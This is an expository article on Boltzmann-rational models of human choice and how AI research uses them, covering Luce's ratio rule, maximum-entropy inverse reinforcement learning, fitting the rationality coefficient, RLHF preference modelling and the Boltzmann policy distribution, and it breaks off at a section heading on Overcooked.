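# Boltzmann-Rational Models of Human Behaviour and Their Limits in Social Interaction

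## The Boltzmann model of human choice

The Boltzmann model predicts what a person will choose by giving each option a probability that grows exponentially with how good the option is for that person. People who fit the model therefore choose good options more often than bad ones, but they don't always choose the best. Psychologists and economists have used versions of the model for more than sixty years, and it is now the usual way to model human behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI). In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls it the default model of stochastic (partly random) choice in reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

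A machine that works around people needs a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each human action in a situation. Such a rule is called a policy. For example, a driver's policy at a certain junction might be to turn left 90% of the time and go straight 10% of the time. One way to get a policy is to record many people doing a task and train a system to copy them. The Boltzmann approach instead starts with a reward function, which scores states of the world and actions by how much the modeller supposes the person wants them, and turns those scores into probabilities.

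### From values to probabilities

For a single choice, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write the probability of option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is the utility of the outcome of choosing c, and E averages over outcomes the person cannot foresee, so E[U(c)] is the value of the option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow value. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option. The name Boltzmann rationality comes from statistical mechanics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability that a physical system is in a state of a given energy.

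*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Suppose route A is worth 4 to this person, route B 5 and route C 1. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 205.7. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row below.

| β | Route A (value 4) | Route B (value 5) | Route C (value 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
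| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | under 0.001% |

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding ten points to all three routes would not change them. The odds of choosing one route over another are exp(β × difference), so the commuter chooses B over A by 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and by 20 to 1 when β = 3. The model also predicts that worse mistakes are rarer. With β = 1, the commuter takes A, which is only slightly worse than B, about twenty times as often as C.

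The formula assumes that the person's choices respond to the true values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to optimise, not learning. To describe someone who is still learning what each option is worth, the paper replaces the true value with the person's current estimate and separately assumes that the estimate approaches the true value over time.

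### One action at a time, or the whole sequence

Most human activity involves more than one choice. A walk to work is a series of turns, and there are two common ways to apply the formula to it. The first treats the whole walk as a single option. In Laidlaw and Dragan's notation, a sequence τ of situations and actions has probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ))

where R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of the walk is the sum of the rewards along it.

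The other way applies the formula afresh at every step:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including the value of everything that comes afterwards. This later value depends on how the person will act, and modellers differ on what to assume. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes two possible assumptions: that the person will choose perfectly from the next step on, or that they will keep choosing with the same β.

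The two versions can disagree even in simple cases. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good paths between two points. One path leaves the start on its own, while the other two share a first stretch and then fork. The whole-sequence formula gives each path a probability of one third. In the step-by-step version, the person first chooses between two equally good moves, each with probability one half. The fork then splits one of those halves, so the paths get 50%, 25% and 25%. In this version, a path's probability depends on how many forks lie along it, and the best path may not be the most probable.

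When chance affects what happens, the whole-sequence formula wrongly treats people as if they could choose the outcomes of their actions as well as the actions themselves. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) therefore rebuilt the model so that each action depends only on what the person has seen so far. The calculation runs backwards from the final step. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations it may lead to, and a situation's value is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the values of the actions available in it. The probability of choosing an action is again proportional to the exponential of its value. When each action has only one possible result, this model gives the same probabilities as the whole-sequence formula.

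### From Luce's ratio rule to taxi drivers

The formula goes back to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, though mathematical models of choice are older. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites psychological work from 1927. Luce's ratio rule, as described in a Decision Science News obituary, gives each alternative a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The rule follows from an axiom that implies that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. If roadworks close route C, the commuter with β = 1 takes A 27% of the time and B 73%, and the odds of B over A are still 2.7 to 1.

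*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows that the ratio rule becomes the exponential formula if each option's utility is defined as the logarithm of its strength. Economists call this version the multinomial logit model and fit it to choice data. Neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists call it softmax.

The Boltzmann model reached AI through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Cundy and Filan recount that the first methods implicitly assumed the person acted optimally, but real people seldom do. The problem also has no unique answer, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues approached the problem by describing drivers' routes through features such as the miles of interstate or the number of hard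 left turns. They required the model to match the drivers' average features. Among all the probability distributions that did so, they chose the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing beyond those averages and is given by the whole-sequence formula.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ziebart et al., 2008) tested the Boltzmann model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model received the start and end of each of the other 7,403 and predicted the most likely route. On average, this matched the driver's route over 78.8% of the distance. A version that applies the Boltzmann rule to each step instead of to whole routes reached 77.3%, and a model that picked the route with the shortest expected travel time reached 72.4%.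 These margins are modest, and most of the predictive success evidently comes from the fact that taxi drivers want to reach their destinations. But the Boltzmann model gives a probability for every route, whereas the fastest-route model gives only one answer. The whole-route version assigned clearly higher probabilities to the routes drivers took, with an average log probability of −6.85 against −7.91 for the step-by-step version (closer to zero is better).

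### Prediction and reward inference

AI researchers use the model in two ways, and the taxi study contains both. The first is prediction. If the reward function is known, the formula gives the probability that a driver will turn into a particular street, and a navigation system could use that to warn of a jam ahead without asking where the driver is going. Laidlaw and Dragan contrast this with imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded behaviour. Imitation learning needs a lot of data from the environment in question, and what it learns there may not carry over to another. A reward-based model can make predictions in a new environment with little or no data, provided that people there act close to optimally.

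The second use is reward inference, which works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state the general form. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward function r after seeing choice c is proportional to the probability of c under r, times the probability that r had beforehand:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

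Suppose an observer does not know whether the commuter cares about speed or scenery. A lover of speed values the three routes at 4, 5 and 1, as before, while a lover of scenery values them at 5, 4 and 1. The observer starts with even odds, assumes β = 1, and sees the commuter take route A. A lover of speed would do that 27% of the time and a lover of scenery 72% of the time, so the probability that the commuter loves scenery rises from 50% to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.27), or about 73%. The strength of the conclusion depends on β. With β = 3 the same choice would raise the probability to 95%, and with β = 0 it would leave it at 50%.

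An observer can use the same calculation to infer a person's goal. Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict where a taxi was heading from the first part of its trip. Setting off west is a very poor way to reach any eastern destination, so a taxi that does so is more likely to be going somewhere in the west. The observer's prior beliefs mostly determine which western destination is most likely.

Many other human actions can count as choices in this sense. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone switching off a robot, which the robot can treat as a preference for stopping where it was over finishing its planned motion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, people explicitly compare two outputs and pick the better one. With two options, the formula becomes a logistic curve, and at β = 1 an output that is one point better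 is chosen 73% of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decisions in this setting, usually with one fixed β for all the feedback.

Inferring someone's rewards accurately requires an accurate model of how they choose. Cundy and Filan imagine someone who needs to cross a city and considers only walking or taking a taxi, because both have worked well before. The person never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. If they take the taxi, an observer who assumes they considered every option may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

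### When other people are choosing too

In the models described so far, the machine only observes the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) has it act as well. In the paper's model, now often called an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The game consists of a set of situations, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the situation changes after both have acted, and a range of possible reward functions with prior probabilities that both players know. At every step, both players observe the situation, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The machine does well only if it learns what the person wants, and its main evidence is the person's behaviour.

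In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot sees what the person made, then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Only the person knows how much each kind is worth. Because the robot makes far more items than the person, nearly all the value of the person's choice comes from its effect on what the robot makes. A human model that scores the choice only by the person's two items leaves out most of that value.

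Traffic changes the commute example in the same way. Suppose the speed-loving commuter drives, and route B's value falls from 5 to 2 when many others take it. With β = 1, the commuter takes B 72% of the time when expecting a clear road, 37% when a jam seems as likely as not, and 11% when certain of a jam. The commuter's tastes and rationality coefficient are the same in all three cases, and only the belief about other drivers differs. These beliefs also affect reward inference. The observer who saw the commuter take route A became 73% confident that the commuter had a taste for scenery. If the commuter in fact expected a jam that would lower route B's value by three points for either type, the observer should be only about 53% confident.

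Formally, one could patch the formula by including the expected traffic in the value of B. But the model would then need a way to form that expectation, and the other drivers are forming expectations of their own. Ziebart and colleagues met this problem in 2010 when they extended their model to several players. They could readily learn one player's policy if they knew all the others. When every policy was unknown, the problem lost the mathematical structure that guaranteed a best fit, so they adjusted the players in turn and accepted that the result might not be optimal. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) write in *Computational Rationalization* that a player in such a setting "must speculate on how the other agents may act".

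The Boltzmann formula describes one person choosing among options whose values are already fixed. When other people are involved, those values depend on what the others will do, whether the person cares about their welfare, and how they will interpret the person's actions. How much accuracy do prediction and reward inference lose when the human model omits these factors?

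## What the rationality coefficient captures

The Boltzmann model uses a single number, β, to represent every way a person can fall short of the best choice, including haste, inattention, a slip of the hand, and a poor guess. It can cover all of these because it relates how often people make an error to how much worse the resulting choice is. With β = 1, people choose an option that is one point worse than the best 37% as often as they choose the best one, an option two points worse 14% as often, and an option five points worse less than 1% as often.

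A cruder model might have the commuter take the best route nine times out of ten and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. Route B is worth 5 to this commuter, route A 4 and route C 1, yet the cruder model predicts A and C equally often. Real drivers often take a slightly slower road but seldom take a much slower one. A robot or a self-driving car has to leave room for human error, so it needs to estimate which errors are likely.

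### Why an exponential?

Plenty of formulas would make costly errors rarer than cheap ones. Researchers have defended the exponential in three main ways.

Luce starts from his axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. If route C is assigned a strength of 1, every other route's strength is the odds of choosing it over C when those are the only two options. At β = 1, this is about 20 for A and 55 for B. By the axiom, the same odds hold in any larger set, so the choice probabilities in that set must be proportional to the strengths. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that choices determine the strengths up to a common multiplier. Utility is then defined as the logarithm of strength, so strength is the exponential of utility by definition. The axiom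 doesn't guarantee that this utility rises in step with minutes saved, or with any reward function a modeller might write down.

The maximum-entropy argument does start from reward. A modeller might know only the commuter's average reward, say 4.68 points per trip out of a possible 5. Many sets of probabilities have that average. As in the taxi study, the modeller picks the set with the highest entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which spreads the choices as evenly as the average allows. The modeller finds this set by maximising H + β Σ p·U while keeping the probabilities adding up to one. The solution is ln p = βU + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. β is chosen to match the known average. It is 1 for an average of 4.68, 3 for an average of 4.95, and 0 for the 3.33 that the commuter would get by choosing at random.

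This fits Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. But the argument is about what a modeller should assume when they know very little, not how people think. If the modeller also knew that the commuter always overrates route C, they would have to add this as a constraint, and the most even distribution would no longer be the Boltzmann one.

The third defence assumes that thinking takes effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a version inspired by thermodynamics, in which people spend energy investigating which option is best. In a simple form of the idea, a person who doesn't think at all picks at random. Moving away from random choice takes 1/β units of effort per unit of information, where the amount of information is Σ p ln(p/p₀), p is the probability of choosing each option, and p₀ is that probability under random choice. The person settles on the probabilities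 that maximise average value minus this effort, and these are again proportional to exp(βU).

For the commuter with β = 1, choosing at random yields 3.33 points on average. Thinking long enough to be sure of taking route B would add 1.67 points, but the effort would subtract 1.10, for a net gain of 0.57. Choosing according to the Boltzmann probabilities adds only 1.35 points, but the effort subtracts only 0.45, for a net gain of 0.90. The commuter therefore does better by stopping early and accepting some mistakes. If this is right, β should fall under time pressure and rise when a decision is easy, so we have no reason to expect one β to suit a person in every situation.

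### Noise in the values instead of the choices

Random-utility models explain the same behaviour differently. In these models, a person always picks the option that seems best at that moment, but each option's apparent value is a fixed value plus a random disturbance. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this idea in 1927 and assumed that the disturbances followed a normal distribution.

If the disturbances instead follow the double exponential distribution, where the chance of a disturbance below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ), the model gives exactly Luce's choice probabilities. Yellott's paper includes a short proof, which one can picture as a race between alarm clocks. Every option has a clock that goes off at a random moment, and doubling an option's strength doubles its clock's rate. The person takes the option whose clock goes off first. The chance that a given clock wins is its rate divided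 by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's ratio rule. β measures how small the disturbances are. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/β, which for the commuter is 1.28 points when β = 1 and 0.43 points when β = 3.

Yellott also showed that only the double exponential distribution can reproduce Luce's probabilities exactly when the experiment includes sets of three options. When people choose only between pairs, other distributions can do so too. Thurstone's normal distribution never matches exactly, but its predictions for pairs are almost identical. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons, as most do when training language models, is therefore very unlikely to learn which kind of noise the annotators have.

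The two explanations predict the same choice probabilities but imply different actions for a machine. Suppose the commuter takes route A, and a navigation system could have steered them to B. The system should have done so if the choice was an error, but not if A really was worth more to the commuter that morning.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails when some options are near copies of each other. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the standard example from transport research. A traveller can go by car or by bus, both take equally long, and only travel time matters, so the model predicts a 50/50 split. If the bus company adds a second bus that differs from the first only in colour, most people would expect the car to keep its 50% and each bus to get 25%, but the Boltzmann model gives each of the three options one third.

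If a traveller values a car and two buses equally, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one third at any β, so it can't produce a split of 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. Reward inference goes wrong too, because an observer who sees that split and assumes β = 1 will conclude that each bus is worth 0.69 points less than the car, even though the traveller doesn't mind which they take.

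The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, a year after Luce's book. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a version with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. When the choice is between the train and any one bus, the traveller takes the bus 60% of the time. With all four on offer, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Under Luce's rule, the train's share would have dropped to 18%. In their model, the traveller first chooses an attribute by Luce's rule, here "bus" with strength 3 or "train" with strength 2, and then chooses among the options that have it. The nested logit model, the usual solution in transport research, also groups the buses together.

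Both repairs need someone to decide which options belong together. Gul and colleagues argue that only the person's own choices can settle this, since a traveller who cares about colour doesn't regard the buses as copies. AI researchers face a similar decision. The step-by-step Boltzmann model groups options because it splits probability at every fork. It would give the expected 50/25/25 if the traveller first chose between car and bus and then picked a colour. But it would also group three routes that happen to share a first street, even though the driver may not see them as related. The whole-sequence formula ignores groups, so if a robot lists a thousand nearly identical ways of walking round a table on the left and only ten on the right, it will predict that people go left.

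The axiom also has a more reasonable consequence. Yellott imagines offering someone coffee, tea or milk, and then offering several identical cups of each, in equal numbers. It seems fair to expect the person to be as likely to choose coffee both times, and the Boltzmann model predicts this. The problem arises only when some options have more copies than others.

### Only the product of β and reward shows in behaviour

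A commuter with β = 3 who values the routes at 4, 5 and 1 chooses each route with the same probability as one with β = 1 who values them at 12, 15 and 3. The formula contains only the product of β and value, so researchers cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones, no matter how much data they have on these choices. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that researchers therefore usually set the coefficient to 1 and estimate only the values. He adds that the coefficient still exists even though they cannot estimate it from the data, and that this matters when applying the model in a specific context.

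Separating β from the rewards matters if, for example, the commuter gets a new job with irregular hours and becomes more tired and careless. A system that combines β with the rewards will infer that the commuter now cares less about arriving on time. The separation also matters when a system has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, because without it the more consistent person will seem to want everything more.

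Separating β from reward requires assumptions or information beyond the observed choices. A researcher can fix the overall size of the reward function by convention, or have people pursue a reward function that the researcher already knows. Observing two kinds of behaviour that serve the same reward function also helps a little, because it fixes the ratio of their βs. The sign of β is ambiguous too. Reversing the signs of β and all the rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so someone who likes route B looks just like someone who hates it and reliably chooses badly.

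### Fitting β to the person

Many AI researchers have simply set β to 1 or another convenient number. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this does any harm, and its results are the best support so far for the Boltzmann model.

The simulations used a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a score, and the researchers scaled all the reward functions to the same size, which deals with the scale problem. A simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations (steering through the grid), comparisons between two finished routes, or emergency stops (choosing where to halt a robot). The system first received five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. It then tried to infer an unknown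 reward function from five more pieces. The researchers compared this fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with an "oracle" that used the simulated person's actual way of choosing. They scored each method by its regret, the share of achievable reward that a robot loses by acting on the inferred reward function. Regret is 0 when the robot does as well as it would with the true function and 1 when it does as badly as it would by acting at random.

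When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the oracle, while the default did much worse if the true β was well below 1. Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a β, as the commuter example illustrates. If a commuter who prefers speed takes route A by mistake, the observer wrongly infers a preference for scenery, and a higher assumed β makes the observer more confident in that inference. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability the model assigns to a mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

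They also argue that a low β does no harm when the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward function remains a best fit at any β. That proof is weaker because it omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the commuter always takes route B and β = 1, rewards of 0, 5 and 0 for the three routes fit better than the true rewards of 4, 5 and 1, because they give B a probability of 99% instead of 72%. The advice to err on the low side rests more on the simulations, where setting β below its true value raised regret very little.

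The researchers then simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an "extremal" bias judged a route mainly by its best moment. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. All of them also had Boltzmann noise with β = 1, but no single β could describe their behaviour exactly.

The fitted β gave lower regret than the default for demonstrations from myopic and extremal people. In one test that combined the two biases, regret fell from 0.37 with the default to 0.11 with the fitted β, close to the oracle's 0.05. Fitting β did not reduce regret for optimists and pessimists, and regret grew with the strength of the bias. The gain for myopic emergency stops was slight and not significant. The fitted β often did far worse than the oracle across the biased simulations.

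A fitted β can absorb a good deal of systematic bias, in the sense that a robot using it loses less reward. It does this mostly by weakening the conclusions the robot draws from the person's choices. In a further test with myopic demonstrations, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted version, while raising it to 5 made them worse. The system does not identify the person's short-sightedness, but drawing weaker conclusions helps as long as the person's choices still point roughly towards the true reward function. At the most extreme myopia, a Boltzmann model with a suitable β matched the behaviour almost perfectly, but the system still failed because nearly every reward function explained the behaviour equally well.

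The same paper reports a study with seven volunteers, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on screen. The demonstrations were deliberately hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the volunteer pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit. The system fitted β on four of the reward functions and tried to infer the fifth. Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which volunteers answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

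Seven people on a coloured grid provide limited evidence, though the results agree with the simulations. A bigger limitation is that the researchers assigned the rewards the volunteers pursued. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that one usually can't assign people a known reward function outside the laboratory, and they leave open how to estimate β without doing so. They also warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

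### Letting β vary

The volunteers steered badly but were good at comparing routes, so each kind of feedback needed its own β. This difference affects which feedback a system should ask for as well as how it should interpret the answers. In the simulations, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons only at high β, even though a person giving a demonstration picks from every possible route instead of two. A very noisy person who can choose anything will probably choose something uninformative, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only options that reveal something about the reward function. Some biases also affect one kind of feedback but not another. An optimist may plan a route badly but can still compare two finished routes, since nothing about them remains uncertain.

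Underestimating β does more harm when a system chooses its own questions. In one simulation the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A system that assumed 1 for all three underrated the comparisons and so asked for too few of them.

β might also depend on the situation. A driver can be reliable on the motorway and erratic in an unfamiliar town. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s) of the state s, so that each state's reward has its own multiplier. The evidence for this version is thin. Lerner planned tests on people playing a cooking game but did not run them, and reports only that the method recovered the right numbers from simulated agents that followed the model. The scale problem also gets worse, because the model can now trade β against reward separately in every state. Lerner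 acknowledges that data from one person cannot separate the two, and proposes observing several people who share a goal. Even that leaves a common factor free in each state, unless the modeller restricts the form of β(s) and the reward function.

Other researchers have let β depend on the annotator's expertise or on how hard a question seems, which they estimate from signals such as clicks and time spent. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* reviews this work and extends the idea further.

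### β in training from human preferences

In RLHF, developers use people's comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score r. It learns scores that make the recorded preferences probable under the logistic form of the Boltzmann model:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

If β is the same for every comparison, its value makes little difference in principle, because the network can rescale its scores to compensate. Varying β between comparisons changes how much each one influences the scores. When two responses have equal scores, a recorded preference pushes them apart in proportion to β, so a comparison with β = 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence of one with β = 1.

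The May 2026 proposal uses this to reduce the influence of cognitive biases. One of its examples is the "Linda problem", in which people read about a woman with a history of activism and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the response the annotator chose reflects such a bias. The formula for β is then

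β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a response with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. At these settings the formula works almost like a switch that turns suspicious comparisons off.

The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. They turned each case into a choice between a correct and a biased answer, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased one in a set proportion of cases. They then trained one language model with β fixed at 1 and another with the variable β, and counted how often each answered new questions correctly. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

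| Biased to correct preferences in training | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with variable β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large effects, and a second language model also improved, from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. Scores on an unrelated test of truthfulness hardly changed. But the gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with β = 1, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The experiments also don't compare the method with simply deleting the comparisons that the judge rates as unreliable, so it's hard to tell how much the formula for β contributes. And since the annotators were simulated, nobody yet knows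 how well the judge would recognise real annotators' biases.

The variable β also depends on which response the annotator picked, so the probabilities of the possible choices may not add up to 100%. Suppose the correct response scores one point higher than the biased one, and β is 1 if the annotator picks the correct response and 0 if they pick the biased one. The formula then gives the correct response a 73% chance and the biased response a 50% chance, which adds up to 123%. The method makes sense as a way to weight evidence, but it is no longer a model of human choice that could predict what an annotator will do.

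A β that depended only on the question would avoid this problem, and the researchers tested something close to it on a smaller set of 205 questions. When only the judge's view of the question could change β, the trained model answered correctly 9.4% of the time, about the same as the 9.9% with β = 1. When β depended on the chosen response, accuracy reached 54.6%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1 either. If three in four annotators prefer the wrong answer, the reward model fits their preferences best by scoring that answer higher, whatever positive β is used for the question.

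## Mistakes that people repeat

The Boltzmann model assumes that people's errors are independent. If route B is one point better than route A, a commuter who takes A on a random 27% of days fits this assumption, because knowing Monday's route doesn't help predict Tuesday's. Taking A every day violates it, because this is a systematic deviation, a departure from the best choice that recurs consistently. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes the same point about training language models, where using a fixed β means treating people's biases as uniform noise.

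Averages can hide whether individuals switch between options or consistently choose different ones. Imagine a hundred commuters, of whom 72 always take route B, 27 always take route A and one always takes route C. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model correctly predicts the traffic on each route every day, but it is wrong about every commuter because it predicts that each will keep switching routes.

Laidlaw and Dragan suggest several reasons why people repeat the same behaviour, including lasting biases, muscle memory and limited mental resources, and they cite psychological research on how consistent people are. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models one such limit, restricted memory, which would repeatedly affect a person's choices.

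### Why past actions don't change the prediction

Suppose an observer knows that the commuter cares only about speed, so the routes are worth 4, 5 and 1. The commuter takes A four days running. The whole-sequence formula makes the probability of a five-day run proportional to the exponential of its total value. With β = 1 and no discounting, a run that starts with four days on A and ends with route x has probability

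P(A, A, A, A, x) ∝ exp(4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + v(x)) = exp(16) · exp(v(x))

where v(x) is the value of route x. The factor exp(16) is the same for all three routes, so it cancels when the observer works out the probabilities for day five. These are the usual one-day figures, with B at 72%. The forecast would be the same after forty days on A. Before the first day, the model gave four days on A a chance of only about 0.5%, but seeing this unlikely event happen changes nothing.

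Laidlaw and Dragan show that the same holds for any task with a known reward function. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of everything up to and including the action at step t is a product:

P(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the policy that the Boltzmann formula implies, and the p terms are the chances that each action leads to each new situation. To predict aₜ from the history, the observer divides this product by the probability of the history without aₜ. Every factor but the last cancels:

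P(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

In a Boltzmann-rational model, a person's next action depends only on the current situation. Past actions matter only if they changed that situation, for example if a commuter bought a season ticket for a toll road. Counting past routes as part of the situation doesn't change the model's predictions unless those routes affect the rewards.

An observer could respond to the surprising run by revising β. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this to a small drone sharing a room with a walking person. The drone models the person as heading straight for a known goal. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every step. If the person swerves round a coffee spill missing from the drone's model, low values of β become more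 likely, the predictions spread out, and the drone leaves more room. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because it measures how well the model fits, not how rational the person is.

This works well when the machine only has to avoid the person, but the machine doesn't learn the habit. The β that best fits the commuter's four days on A is about 0.27. That value gives A the highest probability it can have under the model, 36%, but B still gets 48%.

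### Choosing a policy instead of a route

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential formula to policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the average total reward a person would get by following policy π. For the commuter, we can use the average value per day. The person draws one policy at the start and keeps to it, so early actions help predict later ones.

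Suppose first that the only policies are always A, always B and always C. Each policy has the same value as its route, so the forecast for the first day is the same as before. Once the commuter takes A, Bayes' rule eliminates the other two policies and the forecast for A rises to 100%.

People vary their routes, so the full distribution includes mixed policies, such as taking A on 60% of days and B on 40%, which is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. Each time the person takes A, the model multiplies each policy's probability by how often that policy takes A. The next forecast is the average over all policies, weighted by their updated probabilities. The table uses β = 1 and equal weights for all mixtures before reward is taken into account.

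| Day | Routes taken so far | Chance of A, Boltzmann model | Chance of A, policy distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | A | 27% | 52% |
| 3 | A, A | 27% | 62% |
| 4 | A, A, A | 27% | 68% |
| 5 | A, A, A, A | 27% | 73% |

The last figure is the one Laidlaw and Dragan give for this example. The policy distribution also gives the run a higher probability, about 8% instead of 0.5%. On the first day, however, it gives the best route a probability of only 46%, compared with 72% under the Boltzmann model, because it averages over many mixed policies. The same β therefore represents different amounts of error in the two models.

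A second parameter, α, sets how consistent the modeller expects people to be before taking reward into account. At α = 1, all mixtures get equal weight, as in the table. Smaller values give more weight to policies under which a person nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, and as α approaches zero, only the three pure habits remain.

### Approximating the distribution

In a realistic task, there are too many policies to list, because each one gives probabilities for every action in every situation. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a neural network that takes in the current situation and a list of random numbers, z, and returns action probabilities. Each z corresponds to one complete policy. In their example, a walker fetches apples from a tree on the far side of an obstacle. When z contained two numbers, one came to control which way the walker goes around the obstacle on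 the way out, and the other came to control which way the walker goes around it on the way back.

Training rewards the network for producing policies that score well and differ from one another. In theory, the network should maximise the average of βJ(π) plus the entropy of the distribution over policies. That entropy is too hard to calculate, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn at random without regard to reward. The first network then maximises the average of βJ(π) − d(π), where the discriminator's score d(π) is high for policies that are easy to recognise as the first network's. Training requires only a simulation of the task and the reward function, not human data.

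Predicting a particular person's actions means working out which values of z fit their actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. One estimates each number in z separately, which is slow and can't represent habits that tend to occur together. The other samples 50,000 policies, plays out a game with each, and trains a transformer (the type of network used in language models) to predict each action from everything before it in the game. Because each policy simulates a person with different habits, the transformer learns to recognise a new person's habits from their first few actions.

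The apple task was also a first test. Each simulated walker had a usual direction on each leg and took it between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution predicted the most consistent walkers especially well, but it outperformed the Boltzmann model even for walkers who picked a direction at random. Those walkers still never turned back halfway, while the Boltzmann model still assigned some probability to this.

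### Predicting real players in Overcooked

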